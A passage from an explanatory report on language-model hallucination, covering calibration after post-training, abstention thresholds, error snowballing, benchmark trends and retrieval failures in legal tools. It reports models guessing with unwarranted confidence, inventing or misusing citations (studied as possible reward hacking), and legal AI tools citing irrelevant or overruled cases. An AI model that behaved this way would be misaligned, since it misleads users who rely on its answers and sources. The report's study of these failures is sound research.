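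At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered too often.

The experiment shows which methods would rank higher on a scoreboard, but not whether training a model for that scoreboard would make it more reliable, because it involved no training. The models also ran on default settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four companies.

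Smaller models may not respond to the stated penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of prompt to 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When the prompt stated a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be correct, the threshold made almost no difference to whether they gave them.

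Larger models seem to do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models abstained more often when instructed to use a higher threshold, and that a model's confidence, measured beforehand, helped predict when it would abstain. Moon's results are still a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as proof that a model is estimating its chance of being right, since a change of wording can also produce a high rate.

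### What post-training does to calibration

A model can follow a threshold only if it has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Pretrained models generally have one for short questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. This fits the earlier argument that pretraining removes miscalibration because that lowers the training loss.

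Post-training often disrupts the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast in a small Qwen3 model, where fine-tuning on examples kept confidence calibrated while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

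Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose the evidence in its training favours one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest if the model gives the two answers at those rates. But if correct answers are rewarded, the expected reward is highest if the model always gives the first answer. It then appears 100% confident but is right 60% of the time. This happens even if training never compares guessing with abstaining, so overconfidence does not by itself show that training rewarded guessing over abstaining.

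*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. It counted a model as near-certain when it gave its answer an average probability of at least 95% per token. The pretrained versions gave between 38 and 104 near-certain wrong answers, and the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. Part of this increase came from the post-trained models being near-certain more often, whether right or wrong, so a fairer comparison is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong. Calculated from the same counts, that share rose from 3–4% to 11–26%, a smaller increase but still a serious one for anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

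When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68% of cases, so a check that compares two answers would miss most errors of this kind. Agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers reasonably well in the pretrained models, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score was 0.51 in the post-trained models.

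Moon's results are less bleak. On multiple-choice questions, average overconfidence rose by 9 points between fine-tuning on examples and preference training, while accuracy barely changed. But rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number removed nearly all of the difference in calibration, so in that setting post-training had inflated the confidence figures without destroying the information in them. The results may disagree because choosing among four options is a different task from recalling a name.

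### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answer does not express. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, summarizes two findings from 2025. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic identified "known answer" features, patterns of activity associated with having an answer, and found that a model can hallucinate when these features misfire. Ferrando and colleagues found features that respond differently to known and unknown entities, and showed that changing their activity could push a model towards refusing or hallucinating. On this account, some hallucinations begin when a model processes an unfamiliar name as if it were familiar.

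Just before a model produced its first word, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer, such as "The answer is", with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference between the scores correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. Across ten models and three sets of questions, this difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the difference favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

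Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while others in later layers pushed towards abstaining but were often too weak to reverse the effect. A small separate program that read these components was 12 points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer, and it abstained unnecessarily less than half as often.

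*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied a model that operates web pages and sometimes tries to use a button or field that does not exist. Simple classifiers could predict this error from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no early warning of near-certain errors. When they translated the activity in each layer into a prediction of the next word, false answers took shape in the same late layers as true ones. Two differences in method may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues looked only at answers that ended up with at least 95% probability, which excludes every case where a warning had lowered the model's confidence below that level. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a puzzle with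 one document missing, and a model may detect a missing document more easily than a gap in its own memory. Guo and Li's work on limited storage also implies that a model will rate some false claims exactly as highly as facts, in which case there would be no signal to find.

### How one false statement leads to others

Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a biography gives someone the wrong university, the model may go on to name a supervisor and a thesis that fit that university, and both will be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term "snowballing" for this in 2024, found that a model can keep supporting a claim that it would classify as false if given the claim on its own.

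*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in 11 open models from three families, using a version of Claude with web search to check the claims in their long answers. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3 on open-ended factual prompts. The last column is a rough estimate, made by applying the relative rise to the starting rate.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start (%) | Relative rise from start to end (%) | Approximate rate at the end (%) |
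|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63 | 14 | 72 |
| 4 billion | 27 | 87 | 49 |
| 14 billion | 19 | 82 | 34 |
| 32 billion | 11 | 153 | 28 |

The largest model made the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and the end of its answers, so Chakrabarti overstates the result in concluding that bigger models are less reliable. Bigger models do decline more from start to finish, partly because a model that begins with 63% unsupported claims has little room to get worse. The accurate opening of a long answer from a capable model is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest.

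The study also found that unsupported claims clustered together. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics could produce the same clustering, so Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the effect remained. This does not rule out the possibility that hard passages within an answer, such as a run of questions about someone's childhood, caused the clustering.

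Chakrabarti provides stronger evidence from an intervention, which compared a model's predictions with those of a larger model. The intervention reduced the probability of words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. The method requires running a better model alongside the first, so it is more a test of the mechanism than a practical remedy.

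Snowballing also makes errors harder to detect. After a false claim begins, the model's uncertainty about its next word halves within a single word fragment, because the premise makes the continuation easy to predict. A standard detector based on disagreement between samples scored false claims about 30% lower when they followed another false claim than when they came first in a run.

### Testing the incentive account

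On a test that scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score. It is much less certain that such scoring has caused the guessing in the chatbots people use, because developers publish little about the rewards they use in post-training.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the related idea that models will learn to invent sources if training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. The test was pre-registered, meaning that Naboulsi recorded the predictions before the data existed. Naboulsi asked three open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, using versions of each model saved at four stages from pretraining to release. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with an invented or misused citation rose from 4.8% before post-training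 to 56.7% at the final stage.

However, pretrained models rarely cite anything. One of them gave a citation in 5% of its answers before post-training and in 76% afterwards, so much of the rise in fabricated citations may reflect more citing. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, but it did not. Most of the increase also came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Imitation of a well-sourced style explains that timing more easily than a reward for guessing does.

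Other results fit the incentive account better. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, far more than asking for a longer answer did. A simple scoring program that never checked whether a source existed gave the post-trained output the higher score 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that merely follows the instruction to cite would behave the same way.

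The missing experiment is to change the reward during training and see whether guessing changes. Small-scale attempts, several reviewed by Moon, suggest that it does, though not reliably. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a confidence threshold applied from outside. Che and colleagues found that rewarding abstention can make a model abstain from everything. Moon fine-tuned one model to abstain below stated thresholds, and it learned to answer only 1% of questions at a 75% threshold. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training can change how often a model abstains, but teaching it to abstain on the right questions is harder.

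*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from hallucinating. This objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable, as GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate suggests. The user receives the same answer whether or not the model "chooses" it in any deeper sense.

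Human feedback is a more serious rival explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that post-training often optimizes for human ratings, and that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A developer could correct the scoring on every leaderboard and still train a model to sound agreeable and certain. The two explanations are compatible, and current evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributes. Neither explains errors from snowballing or strong associations, which would persist to some extent under any scoring rule.

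### Have leaderboards and developers changed their scoring?

Some evaluators have partly changed their grading to discourage guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience test, it gave the same explanation for guessing as Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The firm has since added the test to its main ranking. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of that ranking gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate.

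A five per cent weight for non-hallucination can outweigh the gain from guessing. For example, a model might get 500 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and abstain on the rest. If the ranking uses the two results as plain percentages, the model earns 5 of the 10 points for accuracy and 2.5 of the 5 for non-hallucination. If it then guesses on 100 of the questions it skipped and gets 60 right, it earns 5.6 and 1.7, so its total falls from 7.5 to 7.3.

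This is still a smaller change than Kalai and colleagues asked for in 2025. They wrote that adding a few uncertainty-aware tests would not be enough and that the main existing tests needed new scoring. Artificial Analysis sees reason to treat subjects differently, because a made-up fact has no value, while an attempt at a programming task may be useful even if it might not work.

Developers' reports have changed less. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for the net score, so at least one leading company has used a measure that penalizes errors. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.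 OpenAI published such results for GPT-4 in 2023 but left them out of its later reports.

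## Have newer models become more reliable?

On difficult factual questions, the best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than those of 2024, mainly because they answer more questions correctly. Abstention rates have not risen as steadily. Some new versions decline to answer much more often than the ones they replaced and others much less often, so a newer model can give more correct answers and still give more wrong ones.

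### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA

The oldest of the well-known tests, *TruthfulQA* (2021), targets popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so the 58% is not accuracy in the sense used here. The largest models in the study were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans suggested that larger models imitate their training text more closely and so reproduce more of its misconceptions.

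GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, according to the company's March 2023 technical report. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came in post-training. Trainers can correct misconceptions they know about in advance, but they can't do this for the millions of obscure facts a user might ask about, which are the kind SimpleQA tests.

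The table shows SimpleQA results for six models. The GPT-4o figures come from Wei and colleagues. Those for o1, o3 and o4-mini come from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini. The last two rows come from the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, with no scoring rule stated.

| Model | Results from | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
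| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | February 2026 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 71 | 28 | 1 |

Between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half while abstention stayed at about 1%, so all of the improvement came from more correct answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar jump between its own models on SimpleQA Verified, a related test of short closed-book answers, where accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The company's broader FACTS suite, which also covers images and web search, was harder, and the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8%.

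SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so some may have entered the training data of later models. That would raise those models' scores without making them more reliable on anything else.

### The rise in errors with o3

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that both gave more wrong answers than o1, an earlier reasoning model. The increase was clearest on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people.

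| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 31 | 30% |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 26 | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | −12 | 75% |

The system card gives only the first two columns and calls the second the hallucination rate. The two figures never add up to more than 100%, so they appear to be shares of all questions, and the other columns are calculated from them. Published hallucination rates may not be comparable if they are defined differently. For example, OpenAI's 33% for o3 and the 80% in the last column describe the same answers.

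o3 knew more than o1, not less. For every 100 questions, it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, because it abstained on 8 instead of 37. OpenAI's own explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that finding the cause would take more research. The explanation for o4-mini is simpler. It is a smaller model, and smaller models know less.

The same change was smaller on SimpleQA, with 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-5's share of wrong answers was later back at o1's level, though it was measured in a different experiment with different settings.

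### Two trends on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience gives the most continuous record since late 2025, and most of its questions are private, so leaked answers are less of a concern. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three of the models they tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score just under 5. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which also reported that the model was 14 points more accurate than xAI's Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%.

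The next table adds leaderboards that Artificial Analysis published during 2026. Accuracy and net score are the firm's figures, and the other columns are calculated from them. Because of rounding, the hallucination rates could be off by about four points, or about six for Claude Fable 5.2. The last column is the share of answers that were wrong, excluding abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Model | Leaderboard | Accuracy (%) | Net score | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of answers given (%) |
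|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 91 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 33 | 22 | 49 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 86 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65 | 43 | 22 | 63 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61 | 37 | 24 | 62 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 67 | 43 | 24 | 73 | 26 |
| *New question set (version 1.1)* | | | | | | |
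| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79 | 67 | 12 | 57 | 13 |

The two Gemini models show that abstaining can reduce errors without any gain in knowledge. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one fewer right answer than Gemini 3 Pro and 18 fewer wrong ones. If the newer model had skipped questions at random, it would have lost more right answers than wrong ones, because the older model was right more often than wrong. The newer model must have had some usable estimate of which answers were likely to be false.

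GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in April, but its net score was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Per 100 questions, it gave 2 more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 more wrong ones. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked GPT-5.5 and had far more errors to find and correct.

Claude Fable 5 improved on both in a different way. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the model's score at launch in June to leading accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Per 100 questions, Fable 5 gave about as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro but about ten more right ones. Fable 5.1 then gained 2 points of accuracy but also gave about 2 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so its net score stayed at 43. Artificial Analysis recorded the highest net score on the original test, 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

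A hallucination rate can rise even as a model becomes more useful. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but Fable 5 had the higher hallucination rate. This is because the rate divides wrong answers by all questions answered wrongly or left unanswered, and Fable 5 had fewer of these. Those questions are also likely to be harder, so a guess is less likely to be right. The share of given answers that are wrong is a better guide for someone reading the output, and among the models in the table it fell from 42% to about 25% on the original test.

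Accuracy tends to increase with a model's size. Jackson and colleagues found this pattern among open models when the test launched, and Smith and colleagues found that bigger models recall more references. But larger models did not always get a better net score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest in the test.

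### Abstention has gone up and down

Anthropic's newer models have become more likely to guess when unsure, while Google's have become less likely to. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, led by the small Claude 4.5 Haiku, while Google's and OpenAI's most accurate models tended to guess. Seven months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a rate of 55% for Fable 5, in the middle of the field. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when unsure, and its rate rose to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By December 2026, Google's newest models had the lowest rates, with 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

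A fall from 88% to 4% in about a year is too large for a change of questions to explain. It shows that a developer can cut guessing on closed-book questions almost to zero. Google did this while keeping a leading position on everything else, though its most cautious models are not the most accurate.

The published top three do not include Argon's accuracy, but the figures limit how high it could be. The three highest net scores in early December were 67, 65 and 64, all for Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. A model with accuracy A and a hallucination rate of 4% has a net score of A − 0.04 × (100 − A). If that score is 64 or lower, A is at most about 65%, or 66% allowing for rounding. Argon therefore answered at least 13 fewer questions correctly per 100 than Fable 5.2 did at its highest setting, but it gave at most 4 wrong answers, compared with about 12.

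If Argon's accuracy were 60%, it would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. With one point for each right answer and a penalty of p points for each wrong one, Argon would score 60 − 1.6p and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12p. The scores are equal when p is about 1.8. Fable 5.2 would be better for someone brainstorming quiz questions, where a wrong answer does little harm, but Argon would be better for anyone who thinks a false answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good. At a penalty of 9, Argon would score about 46 and Fable 5.2 would score −29.

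A model that knows little can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. On the August leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In December, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Neither was near the top on accuracy or net score.

### How far the scores can be compared

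Fable 5.1 scored 67% on AA-Omniscience and Fable 5.2 scored 79% on version 1.1, but the 12-point difference may not reflect the model's actual improvement because the questions changed. Most models score lower on the new questions, so easier questions probably do not explain the higher score. However, version 1.1 also corrected faulty questions, which could raise a model's score if its correct answers had previously been marked wrong. The size of the improvement is therefore unknown.

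Scores for a single model can also change between updates. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 in June, while the August leaderboard implies about 63%. For Opus 5, the figures are 50% and about 62%. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests, and said that more robust grading raised overall scores slightly. This change and different effort settings may each explain part of the difference. A gap of five or ten points between two models' hallucination rates is therefore weak evidence that one of them guesses more, unless both rates come from the same leaderboard.

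Some entries combine two models. On 9% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The December entries for Fable 5.2 also use a fallback. These scores reflect what a customer gets, but they are a poor measure of what a single model has learned.

### Right once and right every time

The scores so far all measure how often an answer is right. For someone who uses a model every day, it also matters whether a task that went well yesterday will go well today. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks that are easy for people. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

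The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A model attempts every prompt six times, without search or other tools. The strictest measure estimates the chance that a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each. If the model got a prompt right on c of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts picked at random from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of these values for its four prompts.

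This is a demanding standard. Suppose a model gets three of the four prompts right on all six attempts, and the fourth right on five. It has made one mistake in 24 attempts, so its accuracy on a single try is 96%, but its score for the family is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table shows some of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested.

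| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all sixteen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

Newer versions did better than older ones here too. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by 24 points on the stricter measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 9. The models rank quite differently on AA-Omniscience, though. Fable 5.2 leads that test but came ninth on this one, so the model with the most factual knowledge is not necessarily the most dependable on simple tasks.

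About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, rather than errors in recalling facts. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. The failures closest to hallucination made up 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise in the question.

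The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Hedging was more common. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A hedge might warn the reader, but Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so it is unclear whether these models hedge more when they are wrong. A language model labeled the responses. A second model found less hedging overall, but the order of the companies was the same.

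Asking the same question again reveals only some errors. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts it failed only some of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was rarely inconsistent. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so nearly all of its remaining errors would recur on every attempt. Checking with another company's model may not help either, because models tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused little trouble.

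More reasoning made the models more consistent, though mainly on text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Extra effort also seems to do little for recall, since a model can't work out a fact like a stranger's birthday by taking more steps. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2's accuracy at 77% with high effort and 79% with maximum effort.

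These results overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues, who all work at Google, kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. None of those five is among the 18 models in the results, so the selection did not single out any of the 18. Individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts in the final test, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody measured whether people would be right on all sixteen of sixteen tries.

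### Ordinary questions and rare facts

Newer models reliably recall more facts than older ones did, though they still guess at others. The change to AA-Omniscience gives a rough idea of how much they have improved. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing the 600 public questions and those that were saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguished usefully between models. At least 2,400 questions, or 40% of a set chosen to be hard, must therefore have become saturated in less than a year.

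Older models already got common facts right, such as the capital of a country or the boiling point of water, so newer models had less room to improve on them. The tests in this section leave out easy questions, so they provide little evidence of how often current models get such facts wrong. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that they never do, since Hu and colleagues found that models sometimes answer wrongly even when they have learned the facts that determine the answer.

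Errors are still frequent on rare facts. About 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave on AA-Omniscience were wrong. At that rate, a memo containing 20 equally obscure facts would have between two and three errors on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 94%. At an assumed error rate of 1%, which may be closer to the rate on familiar material, a 20-fact memo would have an 18% chance of containing an error. Both chances would be somewhat lower in a real memo, where errors would tend to cluster because one false statement can lead to others.

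Reliability also depends on the subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The leading models have changed since then, but the overall score is still an average over 42 topics. Even the model with the best overall score may be unreliable when a lawyer asks about a little-known local regulation.

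## Do web search and supplied documents prevent false answers?

Web search prevents most false answers to short factual questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 got 49% of questions right without web search, while *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The comparison is rough because the settings differed, but 95% is close to the highest possible score, since about 3% of the questions are faulty. SimpleQA also suits search unusually well because it includes only questions whose answers were found on the web.

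Search is less effective at preventing errors in long answers with citations. In the best available comparison, it cut the share of unsupported claims and faulty code by about half for one model and by nearly a third for another. In most of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source that did not support the claim.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

A retrieval system turns the user's question into a search query and runs it against the web or a private database. It then selects a few passages from the results and adds them to the model's input. Many systems select passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for passages on similar subjects. The model writes an answer from the selected passages, and either the model or other software attaches citations. An error at any step can carry through to the answer.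 If five steps each went right 95% of the time, independently, the whole process would go right only about 77% of the time.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found examples of most of these failures in legal research tools sold in the United States. Sometimes the search fetched the wrong page. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A page on the right subject can also be a poor source. The text of a decision doesn't change when a higher court overrules it, so it matches a search as well as it did before.

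A model can misread a page even when it has the right one. One court decision described an announcement by the defendant, a game company, that it would recognize players' rights in their digital creations. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrongly attributed that position to the court. A model may also answer from its training text instead of the page. Magesh and colleagues think this can happen when the training text contained much more about a general rule than about the exception that applies.

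Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the text was written and left out any case that Westlaw's database flagged as bad law. If so, readers got no link for the claims most likely to be false.

Finally, the search may find nothing relevant, and the model may answer anyway. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. This error was not typical, since accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise.

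### Short questions that need a search

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests search and closed-book recall separately. It includes 2,104 closed-book questions and 1,884 search questions (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Many of the search questions take more than one step, such as finding the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Every model used the same search engine. The table shows results for five of the 15 models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

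| Model | Closed-book: right (%) | Closed-book: wrong, of answers given (%) | Search: right (%) | Search: wrong, of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 22 | 84 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 36 | 78 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 36 | 64 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 65 | 73 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 50 | 68 | 13 |

The two sets contain different questions, so the table does not show how much search improved any one model. But models that recall very different amounts can perform similarly once they can search. GPT-5 mini was 60 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the closed-book questions but only 16 points behind on the search questions. Models also differed in how often they abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 17% of the search questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 4%, so Claude gave slightly fewer wrong answers per 100 questions despite getting 11 fewer right.

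Cheng and colleagues' search set allows a better before-and-after comparison. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so the model's score without search was zero by design. With search, it answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly, abstained on about 21% and got about 18% wrong. It might have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt without search, but probably not many.

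Older models gained much less from search. On an early version of the two-step questions, which make up about half of the set, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. A search tool is therefore not enough, because the model also has to break the question into suitable searches. More searches don't guarantee a better result. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged 3.4 searches per question, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 15 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest.

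In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score on the search test, 85.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Error rates on this test are probably higher than in everyday searches, because the test leaves out easy questions, including some that earlier Gemini models could answer with search.

### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test is closer to professional use. It has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The instructions require the model to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then looks up the sources, reads their full text where it can, and checks up to five claims per answer. A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it. In programming,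 where citations are rare, the judge checks whole responses for software packages and functions that do not exist.

Fan and colleagues ran two models, each with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of responses that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
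| Law | 34 → 36 | 45 → 33 |
| Academic research | 75 → 53 | 84 → 30 |
| Medical guidelines | 74 → 49 | 86 → 29 |
| Programming | 32 → 16 | 26 → 29 |
| Average | 54 → 38 | 60 → 30 |

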